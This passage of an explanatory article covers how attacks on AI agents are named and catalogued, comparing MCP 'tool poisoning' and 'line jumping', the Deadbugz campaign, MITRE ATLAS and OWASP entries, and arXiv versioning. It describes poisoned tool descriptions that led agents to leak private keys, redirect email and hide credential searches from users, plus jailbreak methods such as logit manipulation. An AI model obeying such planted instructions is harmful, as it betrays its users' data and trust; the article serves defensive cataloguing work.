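# Naming and Deduplicating Attack Techniques Against AI Agents

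## What is being named, and how names go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to browse the web, run code, read files or send messages. Researchers who study attacks on agents name the attacks as they find them, without shared naming rules, so a technique may have several names or share a name with other techniques. Cataloguing attack techniques means deciding what counts as a single technique, what to call it, and how to record that two reports describe the same technique.

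The literature on attacks against language models is young and growing fast. Of the 932 papers examined in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), three dated from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026. Attacks that hijack a system or its tools, the kind most relevant to agents, rose from 5% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026.

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that an attacker placed in its input. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) traces the term to a September 2022 post and to an analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a user's text as a command. Both attacks work because a program joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string. Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker's instructions arrive in outside data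 that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Willison (2024) distinguished it from prompt injection with a test that *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Under this test, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted strings. A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon is jailbreaking it, while an email that makes an assistant forward its owner's mail to a stranger is a prompt injection.

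The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A client, such as a coding assistant, connects to a server and requests a list of the tools it offers. The server returns a description of each tool in ordinary language, and the client copies the descriptions into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it acts. Whoever runs the server therefore writes text that the model may treat as instructions.

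### One attack, two names

Two security companies described this opening within three weeks of each other. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning attack", and Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (21 April 2025) introduced "line jumping".

Invariant Labs ran two tests on Cursor, a coding agent. In the first, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained hidden instructions for the model to read a configuration file and a private login key, and to pass their contents along in an extra field when it called the tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call but did not show the full contents of that field. In the second test, Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to a trusted email server, and the adding tool's description contained instructions to send all email to the attacker's address. The agent did so even when the user had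 named another recipient, and the attack did not require a call to the adding tool. Invariant Labs called this variant shadowing.

Trail of Bits made up an operating system and wrote a tool description claiming that the user's computer ran it and that every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix let anyone on the machine read and change the user's home directory. The clients Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

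| | Invariant Labs: tool poisoning | Trail of Bits: line jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the instructions | Description of a tool on an MCP server | The same |
| Broader type of attack | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Defining feature | The model sees text that the user does not | The attack takes effect before the agent calls any tool |
| Safeguard that fails | The user's review of tools and calls | The rule that a tool acts only when called; the separation between servers |
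| Need to call the malicious tool | Yes in the first test, no in the second | No |
| Variants named in the post | Shadowing; "rug pull", a change of description after the user's approval | None |

Trail of Bits treated the names as synonyms, noting that other researchers had called the same attack vector tool poisoning. That is right for the case both companies demonstrated, but the definitions differ in some other cases. If a client showed every description in full, a malicious one could still take effect before any tool call, as Trail of Bits' definition requires, but it would not fit Invariant Labs' definition, which requires it to be invisible to the user. A server could also behave well for several calls and only then send poisoned descriptions. That attack fits Invariant Labs' definition but, on a strict reading, not Trail of Bits'.

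Later writers have distinguished line jumping from tool poisoning differently. The software company PolicyLayer's glossary contrasts line jumping with "ordinary" tool poisoning, in which the agent has to call the poisoned tool. Invariant Labs' second test contradicts this distinction, because the company presented it as tool poisoning and stressed that the attacker did not need the agent to call the poisoned tool.

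### Five kinds of thing in one catalogue

Security catalogues hold entries of at least five kinds, and hidden instructions in tool descriptions supply an example of each.

An attack technique is a repeatable way of attacking, independent of any one product or event. In this example, the technique is writing instructions for the model into a tool's description. A weakness is a type of flaw that lets a technique work. Here, the weakness is that clients pass on descriptions from outside servers as if they were trustworthy. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) documents one in version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. That version did not filter out the control codes that set colour and cursor position in a terminal, so an attacker could make a malicious description invisible on screen.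 Anthropic could fix that flaw in one release, but the technique would still work in clients where the weakness remained.

An incident is something that happened, such as the campaign that the company Pillar Security found in August 2026, reported by Fogel (2026) in *Deadbugz*. One GitHub account sent 23 proposed code changes to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Most of them would have connected the project to an MCP server called productivity-suite, which offered text formatting and summaries. After three ordinary tool calls, the server changed its descriptions to include instructions for the agent to look for passwords and keys and to hide the search from the user. No project had merged a proposal through GitHub by the time of the report. The server's delayed change is the case on which the definitions of tool poisoning and line jumping differ.

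An attack tool is software that prepares or carries out an attack. The term can confuse, because an agent's own functions are also called tools. The productivity-suite server is an attack tool, and so is A2M (Gao, 2026), a research framework that rewrites the metadata of an agent's tool until agents are more likely to choose it, then refines the tool's output to steer them.

Even first-hand accounts mix these kinds. Invariant Labs wrote "We term this vulnerability Tool Poisoning Attack", which gives a flaw and an attack the same name. Pillar Security named the campaign it reported after a file, deadbug-mcp.py, so the incident and the attack tool share a name. PointGuard AI's *Poisoned MCP Tool Descriptions Turn Trust into Risk* gives an incident score to a demonstration by Microsoft while noting that nobody had confirmed a real attack. A count of incidents from such a tracker would therefore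 include some techniques.

### Four naming faults

Synonyms are two or more names for one technique. Hidden instructions in tool descriptions are called "tool poisoning", "line jumping", "tool metadata poisoning" and "tool description poisoning", and the last two both appear in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*. Fogel's phrase for the Deadbugz method, "runtime-gated MCP metadata poisoning", adds a detail, the delayed trigger, but a reader searching for "tool poisoning" would not find it. The problem extends well beyond MCP. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for a single attack.

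Some names are homonyms, used for more than one technique. Invariant Labs used "tool poisoning" only for attacks in tool descriptions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of security risks, applies the name in its draft list for MCP to any compromise of tools, plugins or their outputs. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Tool Poisoning Attack?* includes parameter definitions and return values. A tool that has a clean description but returns a document containing hostile instructions is therefore a case of tool poisoning for OWASP and Practical DevSecOps, but not for Invariant Labs. "Shadowing" also has two meanings. Invariant Labs used it for a description that changes how the agent uses another server's tool, while a passage in a post by Willison explains it as a malicious server overriding or intercepting calls to a trusted one. In jailbreak research,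 two unrelated methods are both called AutoDAN.

Names also go wrong when people confuse a category with one of its members. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a gradient-based attack that uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of characters that breaks its safety training. When Iyer and colleagues merged duplicate names, they needed an explicit rule to avoid merging "GCG" into "gradient-based". For agents, the category that causes this problem is prompt injection, which Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) call a catch-all term in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*. In *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, Fogel (2025) complains about product pages that advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which kind. A buyer cannot tell from such a page whether anyone has tested the product against a poisoned tool description.

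People also confuse a method with its output. GCG is a search procedure that produces an adversarial suffix, a string the attacker adds to the end of a request. Anyone can copy a published suffix without running GCG, and other procedures can produce suffixes too, so Iyer and colleagues recorded the procedure and the suffix separately. A2M and the metadata it writes should also be recorded separately, because a scanner that inspects a server can read the metadata but can't reliably determine whether a person or a program wrote it.

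### Why people coin names, and what a good one does

Credit is one motive for naming an attack. According to Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, the company Preamble was probably the first to discover prompt injection but initially did not publicise it. Riley Goodside discovered and publicised it, Willison named it, and Kai Greshake discovered the indirect form. Willison openly says that someone else made the discovery, but Fogel's article on terminology credits Willison with the term and mentions neither Preamble nor Goodside.

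Publicity is another reason to coin a name, since a company that coins one can expect people who search for it to find the company's website. Invariant Labs recommended its own security software in the post that introduced tool poisoning. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol*, a page that promotes the company's work, offers a free program to protect against "line jumping attacks".

The new name does reflect a real difference in timing, as Trail of Bits pointed out. A malicious tool description reaches the model before the user is asked to approve a tool call, so even a user who carefully reviews every call gets no warning. This difference matters for defence, but it could have been recorded in a note under the existing name.

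*AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* gives the fullest argument about what a good name achieves. It argues that a name can suggest who owns a problem, how to solve it and how urgent it is. "Prompt injection" did so by recalling SQL injection. Security teams recognised the problem as theirs, and AI researchers began to work on separating data from instructions. But the analogy also misled people into expecting a technical fix, because SQL injection has one, and into picturing a well-behaved model that bad text contaminates from outside. The writer thinks that models never reliably follow instructions in the first place, and proposes "AIjacking" to emphasise the outcome, an attacker in control of someone's agent.

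This name would cause trouble as a heading in a catalogue of techniques because many techniques lead to the outcome it describes, though it may well be better as a slogan for executives. Lasso Security gave much the same answer to a reader who preferred the name "goal hijacking", replying that the phrase describes what the attacker achieves and that different techniques can achieve it. Parker and colleagues also separate objectives from techniques because an analyst can observe the wording of a prompt but rarely the intent behind it.

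Willison concluded from the drift of "prompt injection" that people who hear a new term guess its meaning instead of looking it up. Those who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that "prompt injection" meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot. Schulhoff, who writes courses on the subject, admits to having confused the terms as well. Willison calls this drift "semantic diffusion", Martin Fowler's term for a coined word losing its definition as it spreads. Willison next coined "the lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. He made the phrase deliberately opaque, hoping that readers would have to look up the three things. Readers can guess a meaning for "tool poisoning" without looking it up, and their guesses differ.

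### Who bears the cost

Defenders may buy the wrong protection. Fogel points out that jailbreak detectors look for attempts to override the model's training, such as role-play or orders to ignore earlier instructions. An indirect injection can be an incoming email that politely asks the assistant to list the subject lines of the user's last ten messages in its reply. A jailbreak detector may let it through. Fogel, who works for a security vendor, infers this from how the attacks work and reports no test, but the mismatch is plausible.

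Benchmark builders need to know which attacks existing benchmarks already cover. Iyer and colleagues compared three leading benchmarks and found that together they covered at most 6 of 24 combinations of target and technique, with no overlap. Naming did not cause these gaps, but to find them, the researchers first had to read each benchmark's documentation and match its attacks by hand to a common list.

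Reviewers have to judge whether an attack is new. Iyer and colleagues cross-checked claims of novelty and found 76 that were conflicting or suspicious, and manual review led to 33 corrections. Of 2,521 distinct attacks, 1,133 remained classified as new. Iyer and colleagues call that figure an upper bound because a false claim goes unnoticed when no other paper contradicts it.

### Name, identifier and classification

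A name is what people call a technique. An identifier is a code that stays with an entry whatever people call it, and a classification places the entry among others. In OWASP's draft list for MCP, "Tool Poisoning" is a name and MCP03:2025 is an identifier. If OWASP renamed the entry, readers could still find it from a report that cited MCP03:2025.

People who agree about what an attack is can still disagree about how to classify it. Invariant Labs called tool poisoning a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, while OWASP lists prompt injection (MCP06:2025) as a separate risk on the same level. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* distinguishes the two because the malicious text arrives in the tool's metadata, which defences against prompt injection do not check. Jailbreaking is also classified inconsistently. Fogel notes that OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks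 on AI systems, both file it under prompt injection, contrary to Willison's definitions. A new name would not settle these disagreements, but if an entry's identifier does not depend on its place in the hierarchy, maintainers can move the entry without breaking references to it.

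## What the existing catalogues record

Of the existing catalogues, ATLAS is the closest to a registry of attack techniques. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer networks. OWASP publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. MITRE also runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of flaw in software and hardware.

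| | ATLAS | OWASP agentic list | NIST taxonomy | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Technique or sub-technique | Category of risk | Class of attack | Weakness |
| Identifier | AML.T0110.000 | ASI01 to ASI10 | Codes such as NISTAML.015 in the 2025 edition | CWE-1427 |
| Evidence | At least a working demonstration in research | Expert judgement, with examples and attack scenarios | Published research | A type of flaw, with real examples where known |
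| Who decides | MITRE, partly from outside submissions | An OWASP project, after expert review | The authors, after public comment | MITRE, partly from outside submissions |
| Changes | Monthly releases | Dated editions | Dated editions | Several releases a year |
| Aliases | No field | No field | A glossary of terms | A field for alternate terms |

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework is organized much like ATLAS, with attackers' objectives at the top and techniques and sub-techniques below them, all labelled with Cisco's own codes. Cisco decides what the framework includes.

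### The fields of an ATLAS entry

The ATLAS entry for hostile instructions in tool descriptions is AML.T0110.000, "Definition and Instructions", a sub-technique of AML.T0110, "AI Agent Tool Poisoning". In the July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026), the entry has:

- a name, a description and a list of references
- a creation date and a modification date
- the platforms it applies to (here, only agentic AI)
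- an identifier, and a longer code for use by software
- a maturity level, which shows how strong the evidence is

About a fifth of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the file also have a link to a counterpart in ATT&CK.

The file stores the links between entries in a separate section. Some links connect a technique to a tactic, which in ATLAS means the attacker's aim at that stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Others connect a sub-technique to its parent. MITRE lists tool poisoning under the tactic Persistence because a poisoned tool can keep influencing an agent for as long as it stays connected.

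ATLAS has no field for aliases. AML.T0110.000 cites Invariant Labs' notification, but neither its text nor its references mention "line jumping", Trail of Bits' name for the attack, so searching for that name will not find the entry. ATLAS entries also do not keep their former names. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025, but the current entry, AML.T0053, has only the new name. AML.T0020 is now "Training Data Poisoning", but the entry on compromised data supplies still links to it as "Poison Training Data", and the link works only because it uses the identifier.

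Identifiers only help if people copy them correctly. The entry on using stolen web cookies (AML.T0091.001) links to AML.T0103 for the theft itself, but that entry is "Deploy AI Agent". The correct one is AML.T0113. A program could catch this error by comparing the wording of each link with the name of the entry it leads to, and the same check would flag "Poison Training Data". Links to other catalogues are harder to check. ATLAS has separate entries on exploiting software flaws to steal credentials and to evade defences, but both link to ATT&CK's T1211, which covers only evasion.

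The dates in the July 2026 file don't reliably show when an entry's meaning changed or when the entry first appeared. Of the 178 entries, 156 have the same modification date, 27 May 2026, which suggests a bulk edit. To check whether an entry has changed its meaning since an older report cited it, a reader has to compare the two releases. MITRE's notes for September 2025 list "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered" as a new technique, but the July 2026 file gives its creation date as 4 November 2025. A registry would need a separate field for the date of first publication to settle who described something first.

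### Three levels of evidence

MITRE added maturity levels to the ATLAS data in September 2025. A technique is Feasible if someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised test attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The July 2026 file has 18 Feasible, 92 Demonstrated and 68 Realized entries. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that uses the levels to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

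The threshold for entry is therefore fairly low, which suits a young field, because a catalogue limited to real incidents would omit much of what researchers already know how to do. But the levels describe the setting in which someone used a technique, not its success rate, so a Realized technique may work less often than a Feasible one.

A parent entry can also have a higher level than its parts. Tool poisoning as a whole is Realized. Its three sub-techniques have three different levels:

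| Sub-technique | What the attacker poisons | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0110.000, Definition and Instructions | The description or other text that explains the tool to the model | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0110.001, Implementation | The code that runs when the agent calls the tool | Realized |
| AML.T0110.002, Runtime Response | The results that the tool returns | Feasible |

For poisoned code, MITRE cites a backdoor in an MCP email package that stole users' messages. That attack did not depend on the model following hostile text, so a vendor who cites AML.T0110 to show that criminals already use poisoned descriptions is claiming more than the July file supports.

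The August Deadbugz campaign may change that, since its server did send poisoned descriptions. MITRE would have to decide whether a real attempt with no known victim counts as an incident.

Some levels look out of date, so they are worth checking against the entries before reuse. Deepfake-assisted phishing (AML.T0052.001) is labelled only Feasible, although the entry's references include a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million. By MITRE's definitions, it should be Realized.

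### Growth and releases

When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, the catalogue had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the number of techniques reached 84 that November. The July 2026 file has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques under 16 tactics, so the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques has grown by 59% since September 2025.

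Agents account for a good part of this. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at them. That number matches the 14 entries with a creation date of 30 September 2025, which run from AML.T0080 to AML.T0086. They cover:

- poisoning an agent's memory or a conversation thread
- reading or changing an agent's configuration
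- collecting passwords and data through an agent
- sending data out through an agent's tools

By July 2026, 27 entries applied only to agents. Some recent additions are not new kinds of attack. "OS Credential Dumping" and "Process Discovery", for example, are ATT&CK techniques restated for computers that happen to run AI software.

Many of the additions came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense ran with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a new process for outsiders to submit proposals. The team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

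MITRE also changed how it numbers versions. In September 2025, the data was v5.0.0 and the website was v4.6.0, so a reference to "ATLAS version 5" could be ambiguous. The July 2026 data is version 2026.07, and the file format has its own number, 6.0.0. Readers can now tell from the version number how old the cited data is, but not how much changed between versions. With monthly releases, a good deal can change between a paper's first draft and its publication.

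Before the July release, ATLAS had separate entries for publishing poisoned datasets (AML.T0019), poisoned models (AML.T0058) and poisoned agent tools (AML.T0104). MITRE evidently merged them, since the list of techniques in the July file omits all three numbers and adds AML.T0115, which has a sub-technique for each subject. The list doesn't redirect readers from the old numbers to the new ones, so someone following a citation of AML.T0104 from the spring would have to work out that AML.T0115.002 replaced it. A registry that cites ATLAS should therefore store the release with the identifier and check its links after every release.

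### Identifiers tied to an edition

OWASP published the agentic list on 9 December 2025, after more than 100 security researchers reviewed it, according to Polygraf AI's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. According to Giskard (2025), each entry has examples, attack scenarios, prevention advice and references. Companies that explain the list to customers classify the ten entries differently. Giskard calls them vulnerabilities, Polygraf AI calls them vulnerability classes, and Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* calls them risk categories.

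Cycode's term fits best because the entries are of several kinds. "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01) is something an attacker achieves, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07) is a weakness, and "Cascading Failures" (ASI08) is a way for damage to spread. This mixture is acceptable in a list meant to draw attention to ten problems, but a count of attacks by OWASP category would include the same attack under several categories.

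OWASP's codes are poor permanent identifiers because they are positions in a list that can change between editions. In its list for language models, LLM10 meant model theft in the 2023 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2025 edition. Codes such as LLM10:2025 and MCP03:2025 avoid this confusion by including the year, and a citation of ASI06 would be clearer with the edition added.

NIST's taxonomy has kept its title but changed its number. Earlier editions belonged to the NIST AI 100-2 series, while the draft of 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December, is Special Publication 2400-102 E2026. A search for the old number may miss the new edition, and a program that matches references by number would treat the two as unrelated documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by type of machine learning method, by stage of the system's life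 cycle, and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It is intended to give other standards a common language, and broad classes of attack serve that purpose better than a long list of named methods would.

### Where the tool-description attack belongs

ATLAS divides an attack by stage, so a complete account of Invariant Labs' first test needs several entries. In that test, the addition tool's description made the agent leak a private key in an extra field.

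| Stage | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
| The attacker publishes the tool | AML.T0115.002, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools |
| The tool enters the victim's system | AML.T0010.005, AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool |
| The description misleads the agent | AML.T0110.000, AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions |
| The agent calls the poisoned tool | AML.T0011.002, User Execution: Poisoned AI Agent Tool |
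| The key leaves in the extra field | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

Only AML.T0110.000 is specific to the tool's description. The other entries would apply equally to a tool with malicious code and an innocent description. AML.T0011.002 does not apply to Invariant Labs' second test, because the agent never had to call the poisoned tool. MITRE mentions this case in AML.T0110.000 and calls it tool shadowing, using the term in the same sense as Invariant Labs.

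The July release also addresses the competing meanings of "tool poisoning". MITRE adopted the broad meaning for the parent technique and made Invariant Labs' narrower one a sub-technique. Its notes define tool poisoning to include a malicious tool that returns hostile instructions by design, but assign cases where a legitimate tool fetches a document containing instructions planted by somebody else to "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning" (AML.T0099). A tool package that only delivers ordinary malware may not count as tool poisoning. Notes like these are worth copying because cataloguers can use them to classify the cases most likely to cause disagreement.

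Some cases still don't fit neatly under one entry, such as the Deadbugz server, which changed its descriptions after a delay. ATLAS has an entry for publishing a harmless component and later pushing a malicious update (AML.T0109), and another for instructing a model to wait for a future event (AML.T0094). The Deadbugz server came close to both, but it pushed no update to a published package, and the delay was in the server's code rather than in a prompt. A cataloguer could reasonably choose AML.T0110.000 alone or add AML.T0109.

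The OWASP agentic list has no single entry for the attack. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* ties poisoned tool schemas, the structured definitions of tools, to "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) and mentions "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01) as a possible result. "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" (ASI04) also fits when the tool comes from outside. OWASP's separate list for MCP has one entry, "Tool Poisoning" (MCP03:2025), but uses the term in the broad sense. Dumbris (2026), in *The OWASP MCP Top 10*, reported that this list was still in beta in March 2026.

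In NIST's scheme, the attack is a case of indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015 in the 2025 edition). Cisco's framework has a sub-technique called tool poisoning.

CWE has no entry for the attack because it lists flaws. The nearest weakness is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data without letting the model tell that data from the developer's instructions, which describes a client that copies a third party's tool descriptions into its prompt. The entry gives "prompt injection" as an alternate term, so a reader who knows only the name of the attack can still find the flaw. But a program that treated this alias as a true synonym would merge a technique with the weakness it exploits.

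### One label or several

ATLAS is organized as a tree, so every sub-technique has exactly one parent, and its identifier contains the parent's number. If MITRE moved "Definition and Instructions" from tool poisoning to prompt injection, where Invariant Labs would put it, MITRE would have to change the code AML.T0110.000 or leave it with the old parent's number.

The tree prevents double counting, so totals add up, and it gives two people who use it fewer decisions to disagree on. But many attacks combine methods. The ATLAS entry for jailbreaks (AML.T0054) lists role-play, gradual escalation over several messages, and encoding as common strategies. An attacker can use all three by building up a story over several turns and sending the last request in base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits. A cataloguer who may choose only one label has to decide which element matters most,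 and another cataloguer may well choose differently. They could then seem to disagree about whether two attacks are the same when they only disagree about which feature to file them under.

Other schemes, including *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* (2025), allow several labels. Parker and colleagues' separation of objectives from techniques has a similar effect. ATLAS also allows a technique to have several tactic labels. It lists "AI Agent Tool Invocation" under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement because attackers can use an agent's tools to run commands, gain permissions or move to other systems.

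Giving each attack several labels makes overlaps easier to find. A search for attacks that use encoding would return the combined jailbreak, whatever other methods it used. But each entry takes more work to label, and there are more chances for inconsistency. Labels also can't establish whether two attacks are the same, because two different methods can both use role-play and encoding. A registry therefore needs to give each technique an identifier that doesn't depend on its labels.

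### What is still missing

ATLAS is enough for many purposes. When MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it mapped the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques to find the ones they relied on and that defenders could therefore block. A finer catalogue would not have helped much with that, nor would it much help a company decide which kinds of attack to test for. If a whole kind of attack is missing, it makes sense to propose it to MITRE, which accepts submissions and now publishes often enough for a proposal to appear within months.

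However, none of these catalogues gives an identifier to each specific technique that researchers publish. The ATLAS entry for jailbreaks mentions Crescendo, a method that starts with harmless questions and escalates, and cites papers on AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Echo Chamber. It also cites the paper that introduced GCG, but doesn't use that name. The entry also covers removing a model's refusals by editing its weights, which requires a different kind of access. All of these have the identifier AML.T0054, so two benchmarks could both report that they cover it and have no attack in common.

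Two unrelated methods are called AutoDAN. The entry's reference list gives the title of one paper, so a reader who checks it can tell which method MITRE meant. If a report contains only "we tested AutoDAN (AML.T0054)", readers won't know which method was tested.

Adding an alias field to ATLAS would take little work and would solve part of the problem. "Line jumping" could point to AML.T0110.000, and "LLM Plugin Compromise" to AML.T0053. An alias would not work for Crescendo, because making it an alias of "LLM Jailbreak" would treat one member of the category as the whole category, the mistake that Iyer and colleagues had to guard against with GCG.

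If MITRE instead gave every published method its own sub-technique, the ATLAS matrix would become too large to be of much use to the defenders who now read it as a chart. Iyer and colleagues counted about 14 times as many distinct attacks as ATLAS has techniques and sub-techniques, and ATLAS also covers much besides attacks on language models.

It would be better to add a layer beneath ATLAS, with one entry for each published technique. Each entry would have its own identifier, the technique's known aliases, and a link to the ATLAS entry it falls under, with the ATLAS release noted. Crescendo and GCG would be separate entries that both link to AML.T0054. Tool poisoning, as Invariant Labs defines it, would link to AML.T0110.000, with "line jumping" as an alias and a note on the cases where the two definitions differ.

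## Recording sources that change

Each entry in such a layer would be based on a paper, a blog post or a code repository, and authors can revise any of these after a cataloguer has read them. To check the entry years later, a reader needs to know what wording the cataloguer saw and when. Papers are the easiest case because many of those on AI security first appear on arXiv, a free server for preprints (papers posted before a journal or conference has accepted them), and arXiv keeps old versions.

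### How arXiv handles versions

An arXiv identifier such as 2405.13068 gives the year and month a paper appeared, here May 2024, followed by the paper's number within that month. Adding v1 or v2 selects a version. According to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*, every version stays in the permanent record once it is public, and a link without a version number opens the newest one. Someone who follows such a link from a 2024 report may find a 2026 version that the report's author never saw.

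arXiv assigns one DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that redirects to a document's current address) to each paper, not to each version. The DOI leads to the newest text, so citing it does not record which version was used.

A paper's text, title and list of authors can all change between versions under the same arXiv identifier. If an author makes several attempts at a famous proof, arXiv keeps them all under one identifier, even when nothing of the first attempt survives. Authors who split a long paper replace it with one of the parts and post the others under new identifiers. When authors merge two papers, they replace one with the combined text and withdraw the other, leaving a note with the combined paper's identifier. A shared identifier is therefore good evidence that two texts come from the same project, but weaker evidence that they describe the same attack.

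arXiv's dates are more dependable. Authors cannot change a public paper, or even the comments attached to it, without creating a new version with its own date. *To replace an article* explains that silent edits would in effect be backdated. The exceptions are the journal reference, the DOI of a published version and the report number. Publishers can send arXiv the first two automatically, as *Automated DOI and journal reference updates from publishers* describes, so a cataloguer who finds no journal reference today should look again later. Daily email alerts are also an unreliable way to follow a paper, because arXiv leaves out revisions after the fifth version.

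A withdrawal creates a new version too. According to *Withdrawing an article*, the paper's default page then displays the reason and offers no text to download, while earlier versions stay readable through the submission history. By September 2024, arXiv had more than 14,000 withdrawn papers across all fields. Since authors also withdraw papers that they have merged into others, a cataloguer should read the reason before marking an attack as refuted.

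Other servers handle withdrawals differently. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) explains that since August 2023 the biology server has put "Withdrawn:" at the start of a withdrawn preprint's title in its records. A program that compares titles has to ignore the added word. According to *Withdrawing a Preprint*, a withdrawal on the Open Science Framework removes the text and leaves only basic details such as the title and authors. A cataloguer who kept no copy could no longer check the text.

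### One paper that looks like two

The paper with the identifier 2405.13068 was originally titled "Lockpicking LLMs: A Logit-Based Jailbreak Using Token-level Manipulation" and is now titled *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment* (2024). Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it picks one. An attacker with access to the model's internals changes these scores so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The attack targets models in general, not just agents, but a catalogue of agent attacks would also need to keep track of sources whose titles change.

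The attack's name has changed along with the paper's title. It appears to have been JailMine originally. The newest version introduces a method called SSAG (Semantic-sensitive Alignment and Generation) and calls the attack it tests VulMine, though one passage calls it "Vulner", probably by mistake. Iyer and colleagues cite the paper under its new title, date it 2026, and call the attack VulMine in one place and "logit suppression" in another.

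Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, has an entry for the paper in its security database. The entry, which Promptfoo named *Logit-Based LLM Jailbreak*, gives the paper's old title and a link without a version number.

| Source | Title given | Name of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, 2024 | Lockpicking LLMs | JailMine (apparently) |
| Promptfoo | Lockpicking LLMs | Logit-Based LLM Jailbreak |
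| Newest version | Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities | SSAG, VulMine, Vulner |
| Iyer and colleagues | Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities | VulMine, logit suppression |

A catalogue that identified papers by title would count two papers here, and two attacks if it also treated JailMine and VulMine as separate. A program that accepted every name in the table would count six attacks. Even the newest abstract could mislead such a program, because it gives a 95% success rate for SSAG and up to 77% against defended models for VulMine, while the results section reports both figures for VulMine.

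Dating JailMine to 2024 and VulMine to 2026 also gives the false impression that VulMine is a rediscovery of JailMine. It would make VulMine seem to come after "logit-gap steering", a 2025 attack, although the paper that describes VulMine first appeared in 2024.

Matching identifiers show that the two titles belong to one paper. They do not prove that JailMine and VulMine are the same technique, because a paper's content can also change between arXiv versions. Promptfoo's entry for the old title lists the same five models that the newest version tests and describes the same manipulation of scores. By far the most likely explanation is that one attack has two names, but a cataloguer should compare the methods sections of the two versions before recording the names as synonyms.

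*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025), the source for the technique of that name, was also retitled. The first version, dated 30 June 2025, was called "Logit-gap steering: Efficient short-suffix jailbreaks for aligned large language models", and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) still cites it that way. The second version, dated 1 May 2026, has the subtitle "A Forward-Pass Diagnostic for Alignment Robustness". This title kept the technique's name, but both retitled papers lost the word "jailbreak", so a search of current titles for jailbreaks would miss them.

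The pair is also a good test for software that matches papers by author and title. Yuxi Li and Yi Liu are listed first on 2405.13068, and Tung-Ling Li and Hongliang Liu wrote the paper on logit-gap steering, so the surnames match. The full "Lockpicking LLMs" title shares two words with its own new title ("logit" and "LLM") and two with the original title of the unrelated paper ("logit" and "jailbreak"). Software that relies on surnames and shared title words could therefore merge the two different papers and list the two versions of one paper separately.

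### Joining preprints to published papers

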